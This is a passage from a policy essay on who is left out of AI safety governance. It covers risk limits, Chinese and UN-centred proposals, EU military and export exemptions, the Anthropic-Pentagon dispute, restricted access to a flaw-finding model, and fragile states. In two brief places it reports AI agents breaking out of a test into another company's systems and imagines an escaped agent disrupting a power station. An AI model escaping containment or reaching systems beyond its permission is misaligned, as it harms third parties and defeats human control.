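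Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped create modern risk analysis during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and he still wanted firm limits. He proposed a maximum for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should estimate the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it the public must accept. Khlaaf and Myers West find no such limit for AI. Developers write their own limits, using phrases like "large-scale catastrophe" that nobody can check against a number.

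Starr also distinguished *societal risk*, the chance of an event that kills many people at once, from *individual risk*, the chance that any one person dies in a given year. He thought armies and autocracies paid too much attention to societal risk because they wanted to preserve the regime, while democracies used both measures. The distinction describes the gap in many frontier frameworks fairly well, because only a limit on individual risk would cover the woman in Lagos with the wrong dose.

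Khlaaf and Myers West have some evidence that haste affects practice. An American defence task force meant to work out how to evaluate large AI models ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid" experimentation. They also accuse the British institute of relying on general capability tests. They argue that this haste could be self-defeating, because unreliable AI in the armed forces would give China new weaknesses to exploit.

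They go too far when they treat loss of control as speculation that serves the industry. In July 2026, a year after they wrote, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Their account of motives also leaves out cases where alarm about security led to more caution, such as OpenAI's decision to pause work on a model because it might be too good at hacking. But they are right that a race leaves no time to agree on a limit, and the people it affects outside the two competing countries have no vote on how fast it goes.

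### China's offer to developing countries

China presents itself as the alternative. In July 2026 the newspaper Global Times published *AI治理，全球南方国家需要的是什么* (2026) ("AI governance: what do countries of the Global South need?"), by two academics at China Agricultural University. They report that 29 states, most of them in the Global South, had founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan.

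The article treats AI governance mainly as a question of development. A crop-advice system trained on data from large farms may fail smallholders, and a ministry that only buys technology never learns to judge it. The article therefore argues that developing countries should build their own data and skills and help write international rules. Much of this agrees with what African governments say they want, and the advice about buying technology applies to Chinese suppliers as much as to American ones. The article also recommends Chinese experience in smart farming, satellite navigation and digital public services, all of which Chinese companies have an interest in selling. It discusses monitoring for floods and droughts but not the monitoring of a government's critics. Gupta and Reddie, by contrast, cite research on the spread of Chinese surveillance tools in Africa.

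The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sets out the position at greater length in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The report calls for a global system centred on the United Nations, where every country has a seat, and criticises "export controls and technological blockades". That passage doesn't name the United States, but the sources it cites concern the US diffusion framework.

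Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, co-led the project, and contributors came from Brazil, Sri Lanka and an Arab regional body, among other places. Most of the other contributors work for Chinese universities, state bodies or companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ZTE. The writers all came from Chinese institutions or the conference itself, and no contributor came from an institution in sub-Saharan Africa. A UN-centred system would give poor countries more of a voice than a group of rich countries does. It would also suit China, which wants the chip controls to end, has a veto in the Security Council and can expect support from many developing countries in the General Assembly. China's interests can coincide with those of a farmer in Laos, but she has no way to ensure that they do.

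In September 2026, China negotiated with the United States alone. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to Reuters.

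No third government has a seat in the channel between Washington and Beijing. That leaves out the European Union, Britain, Kenya and the 28 states that founded the new organisation in Shanghai with China. If an American agent broke into a hospital network in Nairobi, the channel would not directly help the hospital. Either power could raise other countries' concerns, and China has said that it speaks up for them. But those countries can't instruct China, and may learn what it said only if it chooses to tell them.

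### The case for a national security approach

Some threats require the powers of a state. A developer can refuse to help with a nerve agent, but it can't arrest the person who asked, search a laboratory or oblige every DNA supplier to screen its orders. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments can run national security tests, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's answer about a pathogen is dangerous, testers have to know what would work, and few people outside a defence laboratory should know that. Britain's institute can consult the Ministry of Defence's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, but a charity in Nairobi could not, and most of its staff would probably not want it to.

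Talks between two great powers can protect people in countries that don't take part. Suppose an escaped American AI agent disrupts a Chinese power station and the Chinese government mistakes this for an attack. A call between the two governments within the first hour might prevent retaliation. If the two countries fought, the effects on trade and food prices would harm even countries that had never built an AI model. Two governments can also agree faster than 193, and their companies train most of the leading models. For a danger like this, leaving Kenya out of the first talks may be reasonable if it lets them happen sooner.

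These arguments are strong for weapons, large cyberattacks and war. They don't explain why the British institute had to stop looking at bias, which needs no secret knowledge, or why an American testing body should oppose other countries' regulations. They also don't support the wide exemptions that many frameworks give to military AI. Secrecy can also do harm. If a defence scientist finds that a model gives dangerous help and tells the developer, the developer can fix it for everyone. If the government instead classifies the finding to keep an advantage, people in other countries remain exposed and have no way to know it.

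Governments could partly address this by deciding in advance who will get the results. In 2023, Britain planned to share its findings with other countries where developers would release the models, whenever it could do so safely. Kenya has some chance of hearing about a fault through the international network because it is a member, but Nigeria, which has about four times as many people, is not.

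## Military exemptions, borders and restricted access

Legislators have exempted armed forces and intelligence services from much of AI safety law. Other rules exclude people because of where they live. In 2026, Anthropic gave its best tool for finding software flaws only to organisations it had selected, so everyone else had to wait for the flaws to be fixed.

### The exclusions in European law

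Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The word "exclusively" limits it, so if a defence ministry lends its drone-image software to a flood relief agency, the Act covers the relief work. If border police and an intelligence service buy the same face-matching program, the Act binds only the police, and a traveller wrongly flagged by the program may never learn which of them was using it.

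The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and countries outside Europe can join it. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law, including human rights law. If a government uses this exemption, a person under surveillance could still rely on an older human rights treaty, but not on the new duties to assess an AI system's risks and to document it well enough for people to challenge its decisions.

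Both bodies were legally limited in what they could regulate. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts defence outside its remit. The EU's legislators also reasoned that international law was better suited to regulating lethal force. That is a fair reason to exempt weapons, since the laws of war already protect civilians, but not to exempt an intelligence service that sorts through people's messages in a country at peace, where those laws don't apply.

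### Selling abroad what the EU bans at home

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer the emotions of people at work, except for medical or safety reasons. On a plain reading, a company in Lyon could still legally sell such a system to a call centre in Nairobi. The ban covers placing the system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but the Act defines the first two as supply within the Union, and the employer using the system would be in Kenya. On that reading, the Act does not protect the call centre's staff.

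Small changes to the arrangement would make the Act apply. If managers in Nairobi send the scores to a head office in Paris that acts on them, the Act applies because the system's output is used in the Union. It may also apply if the Lyon company does the monitoring itself, because the company would then be a user established in the Union. A Kenyan worker's protection would therefore depend on a contract she has probably never seen.

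The European Parliament tried to close this gap in June 2023, when it voted for a text that would have applied the bans to companies in the EU that sell banned systems elsewhere, but the final law doesn't contain that clause. EU export rules from 2021 partly close the gap. They require companies to get a licence to export certain surveillance goods, and authorities can require one for other goods that might be used for repression. But those rules concern covert surveillance, and call centre staff usually know that their employer is monitoring them.

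There are two reasonable arguments against extending the European ban to exports. Kenya has its own parliament, and Kenyans didn't elect the Europeans who would be deciding for them. And if European companies can't sell these systems to Kenya, a supplier from another continent might. The first argument is weaker, because Kenya could still allow or build the systems under an export ban. The ban would only stop European companies from profiting abroad from something their own governments consider too harmful for European workers.

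### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer's terms of service can apply to customers everywhere, so in principle they can protect people the law leaves out. But a powerful customer can negotiate those terms away. The US Department of Defense began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September the department insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all but two restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

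In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive explained why the company refused to allow its AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to the weapons because current models aren't reliable enough, but he thought such weapons might one day be vital and had offered to help with the research.

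The department denied wanting either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and wrote that the department had no interest in it, DW reported. He asked for Claude to be available for "all lawful purposes" and warned that a refusal could endanger troops, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Judging by these statements, the two sides wanted similar results but disagreed about who should guarantee them. If buying location records is lawful, the department's wording permits it but Anthropic's doesn't. An Anthropic spokesperson complained in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) that a late compromise would have let the department disregard the safeguards "at will".

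When the deadline passed on 27 February, the administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk. It also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The official letter Anthropic received in March was narrower and affected only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts, as Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

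The department used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and courts have disagreed about whether the designations were lawful. In August a judge in California found one to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that only the company's conduct counted (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the department believed its contract allowed. The dissenting judge replied that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this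 kind of risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and two days later the court still hadn't decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the department and its contractors can't use Claude in defence work, but other agencies can under the September ruling.

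The two sides disagree about what the limits are. The department's research chief, Emil Michael, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms also prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it kept only two restrictions, or with Amodei's February list of existing military uses, which included operational planning. Relations aren't wholly hostile, though. On 3 December officials met Anthropic and five other companies to discuss audits and internal controls under a voluntary White House accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

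At an early stage of the case, the appeals court weighed a contained financial loss to one private company against the harm of judges managing the Department of War's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The comparison left out harm to the people whom the department might watch or target with Claude.

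### Whom the surveillance limit covered

Anthropic's surveillance limit never covered foreigners abroad. Amodei used the word "domestic" and in the same paragraph supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Anthropic's complaint to the court, which Wittes (2026) quotes in *The Situation*, uses the phrase "surveillance of Americans en masse". Neither wording protects a Kenyan woman in Mombasa, but only Amodei's clearly protects her daughter, a student in Ohio, who is inside the country but isn't American.

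The limit on fully autonomous weapons would protect people in any country, even though Amodei's stated concern was for American troops and civilians. But it covers very little of what armies do with AI. Scientific American cites Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, as saying that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, because they reportedly produce huge lists of targets for a human to approve. Wittes suspects that the weapons half of the dispute was hypothetical, because the American military doesn't use weapons with no human involved.

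OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Anthropic's deadline and amended it on 2 March after criticism. The table compares the positions, using the contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| | Anthropic | The department | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | Any lawful use | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", even with bought data |
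| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | Any lawful use | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires a human |
| People abroad | Supports lawful foreign intelligence | Any lawful use | Existing intelligence law applies; no further limit |
| Safeguards against breaches | A usage policy and restrictions built into the model | The department's own compliance with the law | OpenAI's filters, its security-cleared staff, cloud access only |

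OpenAI's amended terms partly meet Amodei's concern by prohibiting the use of purchased records to track Americans. The department accepted this within days of its break with Anthropic, so the demand was possible to meet. OpenAI also says its contract holds the department to today's surveillance and weapons rules, even if the government later loosens them. However, the wording of the surveillance ban leaves its scope in doubt. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* questions what a ban on "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance means for Americans whose data is swept up in a large collection aimed at someone else.

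OpenAI's clause is narrower for foreigners than Anthropic's. In American intelligence law, a "U.S. person" is roughly a citizen or permanent resident, so the clause leaves out the student in Ohio if she is on a temporary visa. She would have to rely on the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which the contract also mentions, but it restricts searches inside the country, so her mother can't rely on it. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. This protects people abroad for now, though the published terms don't rule out such an agreement.

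### Reasons for a domestic limit, and the objection

The usual legal reason is that American law treats the two groups differently. The Fourth Amendment protects domestic communications, while Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 allow agencies to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. A company that adopts the same boundary can say that it is holding the government to its own principles. There is also a political reason: a government can arrest, tax and prosecute its own citizens, so mass surveillance of them can help it stay in power in a way that surveillance of people in other countries can't. But American forces have also invaded other countries and bombed and imprisoned foreigners, who can't vote the American government out.

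OpenAI argues that running its models only in its own cloud lets it check for breaches, and that it could end the contract if it found one. Some limits are easier to check this way than others. If an analyst uploads ten million phone records, a filter may detect bulk tracking, but it can't easily identify which phones belong to Americans. A ban on bulk tracking of anyone would be easier to enforce, but it could also rule out useful work, depending on how a developer worded it. Wittes gives the example of a dataset showing where Americans live in an area the military is considering bombing. The same kind of data could also spare local families. He adds that "mass surveillance" has no fixed meaning in American law, and that even cameras outside the Pentagon might count.

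Kristina Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, argues in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (2026) that such limits turn the rest of the world into a legitimate target for AI-enabled mass surveillance. She points to the Israeli military, which used Microsoft's cloud to store and analyse millions of Palestinians' phone calls. She offers no evidence that the United States is already using generative AI this way, and suggests that the department may be too busy with its wars to start. The legal gap she describes still exists, however, and neither company tried to close it.

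Irion expects little from contracts and thinks only restrictions built into the model would work reliably, although she doubts companies would find them profitable. The September ruling gives companies another reason to avoid such restrictions, because the majority held them against Anthropic. She would prefer a binding treaty, with the national security exception limited to actual defence. In the meantime, she wants the EU to demand the same safeguards for its citizens' data that Americans have. That might work for Europeans, but Kenya has much less bargaining power.

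The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, would prefer a statute. Its *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) blames Congress for leaving people's privacy to closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. A statute would bind every supplier and outlast any one contract, but Congress answers to American voters, so it might well set the same limits. Secrecy also makes any such limits harder for outsiders to judge. In TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, named civilians in conflict zones among the "biggest losers" because technical and other barriers hide what military AI does in war.

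### Who may use a model that finds software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company didn't release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all based in the United States. Nine are technology companies, among them Microsoft, Google and Apple, and the other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. More than 40 other organisations got access.

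Access widened fairly quickly. In mid-April Anthropic promised the model to British financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). On 2 June it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Most of these organisations provide critical infrastructure to many more countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that the new members included Samsung and NATO, and that Anthropic was planning a wider release of models of this class.

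Governments and financial institutions around the world had taken notice of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to CP24's *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). Even if organisations in 30 countries had access, that would cover fewer than one in six members of the United Nations. A central bank in Accra or Dhaka has the same reason to want the model as a bank in London, but may find it harder to qualify. Every Glasswing partner has to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which protect the model from theft but also exclude organisations with weak security, which probably need the most help. Anthropic also worked with the US government on the expansion, so a foreign bank's chances may depend partly on Washington.

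The case for restricting access is that each additional member raises the chance that criminals get in. If, for illustration, each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting criminals use its access, the yearly chance that at least one does so is about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. The number of attackers who get in also matters, but a single skilled one could do a lot of damage.

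The benefits don't grow as steadily, because much of the world runs the same software. Glasswing's first members found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and anyone who installs a fix benefits from it, as with the Firefox repairs. A second team checking the same code will find less than the first. On this reasoning, a small group that maintains widely used software can protect most people at modest risk.

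That reasoning doesn't cover software that only one country uses. A finance ministry's payroll system or a regional mobile money service may contain flaws that no Glasswing member has any reason to look for. If criminals get a similar model before the ministry does, the ministry is worse off than if neither had one. Anthropic could let a trusted body, such as a regional cyber security centre, scan the code for several countries, which would add one member instead of dozens. Some governments would hesitate to hand their code to outsiders, and governments would still need programmers to fix the flaws.

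Users can also lose access they already have. The United Nations panel on AI expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models, and it sees an advantage in open-weight models because their producers can't withdraw them. An open-weight model with Mythos's abilities would solve the Accra bank's access problem, but it would also make the same tool available to any criminal at the same time.

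### What each exclusion would need

| Excluded by | Who is left out | What would help | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | People whom armies and intelligence services watch or target | Rules that bind the agencies, with an inspector or court able to see secret uses | The legislature of the country doing the watching, or several governments by treaty |
| Place | People outside the territory where a ban applies | An export ban, or an equivalent ban where they live | The exporting country or their own |
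| Access | Organisations whose own software no member checks | Scanning by a trusted body, and help with repairs | The developer, with money from governments or donors |

The access problem looks the easiest to solve, because a developer could start on it without new legislation. An export ban needs a majority in the exporting country, and the EU came fairly close to one in 2023. Exclusion by use is the hardest to end. The people it affects abroad can't vote in the country that is watching them, and they can't rely on a supplier to refuse on ethical grounds, because the Pentagon found another supplier in less than a day.

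## Weak states in AI risk: threat, assumption or place of harm

Many of the people left out of bans, treaties and access schemes live in countries that foreign officials call weak, fragile or failed. *State failure* is a contested label for a government that cannot control its territory or provide basic services. The label matters for AI because it can describe two concerns. An official who sees a weak state as a source of danger will try to protect other countries from it, while one who sees its inhabitants as in danger will try to protect them first.

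### How failed states became a threat

The term "failed state" spread after the Cold War, when many poor governments lost the support of a superpower. In 1992 the magazine Foreign Policy published "Saving Failed States", which gave Bosnia, Cambodia, Liberia and Somalia as examples. Marshall and Cole write in *The Problem of “State Failure” and the Complex Societal-Systems Approach* that other writers soon applied the term to developing countries whose survival was much less in doubt.

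American intelligence had a large part in defining state failure. In 1994 the US government set up the State Failure Task Force, a group of scholars funded by the Central Intelligence Agency, to find warning signs of a crisis about two years ahead. The group first defined failure as a collapse of central authority lasting several years, but found fewer than 20 cases since 1955, too few for statistical analysis. It then added civil wars, mass killings and sharp turns towards autocracy, which produced almost six times as many cases, according to Logan and Preble's *Fixing failed states*. The task force also broadened the definition because lesser crises caused problems for American foreign policy. The change built American concerns into what looked like a neutral description of other countries, though an intelligence agency has good reason to study coups. The task force dropped the word "failure"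 from its name in 2003 because it sounded pejorative.

After al-Qaeda attacked the United States from Afghanistan, President Bush declared in his 2002 security strategy that failing states now threatened America more than conquering ones did. Simons and Tucker (2007) quote Condoleezza Rice, his secretary of state, calling weak and failing states "global pathways" for criminals and terrorists. Coggins (2014) recalls in *Strong States, Weak States, and Nontraditional Threats* that officials in Washington had previously thought of these countries as humanitarian problems.

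### Rotberg's scale and the fragility indices

The political scientist Robert Rotberg gave one of the most influential accounts of state failure. In his early-2000s chapter *Failed States, Collapsed States, Weak States*, he argues that states exist to deliver *political goods*, the things citizens can expect from their government. He ranks security first because the other goods depend on it, followed by courts and law, then political freedom, then services such as clinics, schools and roads.

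A strong state does well on all of these, and a weak one does well on some. A failed state is usually fighting a long war against some of its own people and provides little to the rest. A collapsed state has no central authority. Rotberg listed Afghanistan, Angola, Burundi, the Congo, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Sudan as failed, and Somalia as collapsed. He mostly blamed rulers. Mobutu Sese Seko, for instance, let the roads of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) decay while he paid for loyalty. Rotberg also saw a danger to other countries, writing in *The New Nature of Nation-State Failure* that failed states harbour warlords and terrorists.

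Rotberg's treatment of Sri Lanka shows how much a state's classification depends on whose experience counts. The country had been at war for 19 years, and Tamil rebels had at times held up to 15% of its land. Rotberg classed it as weak but never close to failure, because the government worked reasonably well for about 80% of the population. He notes that schools and hospitals functioned to some extent even in the war zone, but a Tamil family there might have judged the state differently.

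The Fund for Peace, a research group in Washington, has turned such judgements into scores since 2005 in its Failed States Index, which it renamed the Fragile States Index in 2014. Software analyses news reports, researchers add public statistics, and experts review the results. The index has 12 indicators, such as public services, refugees and human rights, each worth up to ten points, so the worst possible total is 120.

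The Elcano Royal Institute's *‘Failed States’ in Sub-Saharan Africa* objects that aggregate indices miss the wide range of capacity within one state. Suppose two countries both score 70, but one has honest courts and few clinics, while the other has good clinics and judges who obey the president. A patient with a complaint about a medical chatbot would do much better in the first country, while a patient who needs a doctor to correct the chatbot's advice would do better in the second.

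### For whom a state fails

Charles Call wanted analysts to abandon the term. Call (2008), in *The Fallacy of the ‘Failed State’*, sets out six problems, which Marshall and Cole summarise and answer:

- It groups very different countries together.
- It encourages stronger states to prescribe the same remedy everywhere.
- It avoids arguments about democracy by discussing technical institutions.
- It confuses peace with statehood.
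- It measures every country against a Western model of the state.
- It obscures the West's own part in weakening states.

The first objection matters in practice. North Korea has an effective police state and a huge army, while Liberia has struggled to keep order, yet both can appear on a list of weak states because both serve their people badly. Training the police might help Liberians, but in North Korea it would strengthen the people's main oppressor. Marshall and Cole reply that any useful category groups unlike things, as "middle income" does with Brazil, India and China. That is true, but unlike "middle income", the label "weak state" has been used to argue for sending troops.

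On the Western model, they answer that people everywhere seem to need a state, because state collapse goes together with war. This supports having some kind of state, but it doesn't show that the indices describe the right kind. NYU DRI's *Top 5 reasons why "failed state" is a failed concept* points out that colonial powers created many states that have never controlled all their territory. These states have not lost an ability they once had, so "failed" misdescribes their history. The article also finds that a narrow measure of failure mostly detects wars, which researchers could count directly.

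Morten Bøås and Kathleen Jennings (2005) object to treating the state as if everyone in it had the same interests. In *Insecurity and Development*, they replace the question of whether a state is failing with "For whom is the state failing and how?" A ruler may gain from weak courts because judges then cannot question his contracts. According to Rotberg's chapter, Siaka Stevens, president of Sierra Leone until 1985, weakened official institutions, built a private force and profited from the diamond fields. Stevens benefited from a state that failed most Sierra Leoneans. Bøås and Jennings would keep the term "failed state" only for studying human security, meaning whether a state serves the welfare of most of its citizens.

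In *'Failed States' and 'State Failure'*, Bøås and Jennings (2007) later asked when outsiders use the label "failed state". They looked at Afghanistan, Somalia, Liberia, Sudan and Nigeria's Niger Delta, and concluded that the label is political and rests mainly on Western views of Western security. Five cases are too few to show how common this is, though the history of the American task force suggests the same conclusion.

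Rotberg later replied that these states have failed their own constituents, whatever foreign experts think, and that the shortfalls can be measured. In *Failed States*, written for E-International Relations, he lists poor security, schools, health services and water among them. His position is closer to that of Bøås and Jennings than the dispute suggests, since both sides judge a state by what its people receive. They disagree about whether a national score can capture what people receive.

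People do die because of weak institutions, whatever their countries are called. *Weak States and Global Threats* (Patrick, 2006) reports that fragile states are 15 times more prone to civil war than rich ones, and that people there are more likely to be malnourished and to die young. Better measures also answer part of Call's case. The State Fragility Index, which Marshall helped create, assesses a state's effectiveness and legitimacy in politics, the economy, society and security. Exposure to war makes up less than an eighth of the scale. Readers can use the separate scores to tell North Korea's problems from Liberia's. But each score covers a whole country, so a Tamil family's situation would not show up in Sri Lanka's average.

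### What weak states export

The claim that weak states endanger strong ones is easier to test than the label itself. Stewart Patrick, an American foreign policy researcher, examined the claim by type of threat in a 2006 article and in his book *Weak Links* (2011). The table draws mainly on the 2006 article, with some evidence on terrorism and crime from Patrick (2017), in *Civil Wars & Transnational Threats*.

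| Threat | Link with state weakness | Where the danger often lies |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Limited; most terrorism in war-torn states is local | Weak but functioning states, such as Kenya and Pakistan |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Depends more on a government's will than its capacity | A few governments, and manufacturers in countries with poor export controls |
| Organised crime | Strong for heroin and human trafficking, weaker for cybercrime and money laundering | Places with banks, transport and good communications |
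| Infectious disease | Stronger; poor health systems miss outbreaks | Poor countries above all, though SARS came from China |
| Energy | Unstable producers make supplies less reliable and more expensive | Particular oil exporters, such as Nigeria and Iraq |

A corrupt government that keeps the airport and telephone network running is more useful to terrorists and criminals than no government, because they need some of the same things as honest businesses. In intercepted messages from Somalia in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda members repeatedly complained that it was hard to raise money, travel and communicate. The country's collapse also left them more exposed to American attack. Money launderers need banks, which the weakest states often lack.

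The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragile States Do Not Automatically Threaten U.S* quotes the conclusion of Patrick's book that most fragile states pose no significant security risk "except to their own people". The war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo may have killed more than five million people between 1996 and 2008, yet Patrick finds that it had little material effect on the United States. Some of the evidence that fragile states do threaten Americans comes from how officials classify deaths. About 80% of the Americans counted as killed by terrorists between the September 11 attacks and 2015 died in combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, where their government had sent them partly to deny terrorists a haven.

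Patrick's evidence predates current AI models, which could weaken part of his explanation. A capable model might supply skills that a criminal in a collapsed state cannot find locally. An open model is the more likely source because, once downloaded, it can run on a laptop without an internet connection. Disease is already the exception among the threats he discusses, because a poor country's inability to detect an outbreak can lead to deaths anywhere.

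### A gap in export controls

America's short-lived Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion treated some countries as gaps in control. Its strictest tier consisted of places under American arms embargoes, plus Macau, so Somalia, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were in the same tier as China and Russia. Haiti was included, although nobody expected it to train a frontier model, because officials had reused a list drawn up for weapons. Some countries were on that list because of internal conflict.

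Officials set quotas for the middle tier to stop buyers from passing chips, or the use of them, to China. That tier included Switzerland and Poland as well as most of Africa, so the officials clearly weren't sorting countries by the strength of their institutions.

Patrick's account of nuclear smuggling suggests that this was sensible. Abdul Qadeer Khan, Pakistan's leading nuclear scientist, sold weapons technology abroad for over two decades. His network relied on Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey, which had factories but didn't adequately enforce export controls. In a seemingly similar case from 2025, Singapore charged three men with misleading suppliers about who would use some servers. Its law minister said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. If smugglers prefer places with efficient ports, barring Somalia does little to stop them.

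The chip rules were also meant mainly to protect Americans and their allies. They did not address the danger to people in countries with weak border control, which would also let in the smuggled AI-guided weapons that Abungu and colleagues fear.

### The institutions behind a transparency report

Other AI policies assume that all institutions are strong. Orembo argues that safety proposals often rely on working courts, powerful data protection authorities, steady electricity, formal jobs that generate records, and a press able to expose failures. Publishing information about a system can have consequences for the company that built it where these exist, but may change nothing where they don't.

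California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model. The report must include the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

Suppose a hospital in Oakland and a clinic in Asmara, the capital of Eritrea, use such a model to translate instructions into Tigrinya, which the developer's report doesn't list as a supported language. The model turns "antibiotics" into "insecticide", as Google Translate did, and a patient in each city stops taking her tablets and becomes seriously ill.

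In Oakland, the hospital's records show what the patient received. Her lawyer finds the transparency report and can argue that the hospital used the model outside its stated range. A 2024 federal rule strengthens her case, because it required hospitals that receive federal money to have qualified translators check machine translations of critical texts. A local newspaper can ask the hospital and the developer for an explanation. The attorney general probably couldn't act on her injury under SB 53, because the developer published what the law requires. But the hospital has good reason to settle and hire a translator, which would protect later patients.

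The few people in Asmara with a good enough internet connection can read the same report. The Eritrean government closed the country's private newspapers in 2001 and has never implemented its 1997 constitution, so there is no independent reporter to pursue the story and little hope of suing a state clinic. The clinic may not have kept the translation. The developer has met the same legal duty in both cases, but in the Asmara case nobody has a reason to change anything.

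Even moderately weaker institutions can greatly reduce the share of failures that are corrected, because correction takes five steps. Someone must notice the harm, keep a record, connect it with the published report and persuade a court or newspaper to act, and the company or hospital must then respond. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 33% of failures lead to a correction, compared with about 3% if each step succeeds half the time.

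Still, if the Oakland complaint led the developer to correct the model's Tigrinya, patients in Asmara would benefit too. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has argued that safety travels with the technology when countries agree on how to test it and assign responsibility. That can work for a fault in the model, but it won't help when the clinic has nobody to check a prescription, or when a language has too few speakers abroad for anyone to bring a case.

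Orembo wants a regional safety institute under the African Union, because building one in each of Africa's 54 countries would be unrealistic. She would involve civil society groups, which often hear about harm long before it reaches an official report. Her plan would improve the first few steps more than the last ones, since an institute could document a fault but might not be able to make a foreign company pay for it.

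Her contrast between safe and unsafe backgrounds also needs care. Around 2002, Rotberg placed Kenya among the weak states that might be heading for failure. Today, as Orembo notes, Kenya's communications regulator supervises trials of new AI applications in a scheme known as a *sandbox*. A developer that looked only at an old list of fragile states might wrongly assume that nobody in Kenya would read its report.

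### From what comes out to what happens inside

A developer might reverse a decision based only on threats from a country if it also considered the harms and benefits to people there. Suppose a company offers a health chatbot in a country with weak institutions. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone there uses the underlying model in an attack that kills 1,000 people abroad, which is 0.1 expected deaths. The chatbot's wrong answers kill 40 people in the country, while its right answers save 60 who would otherwise have had no advice.

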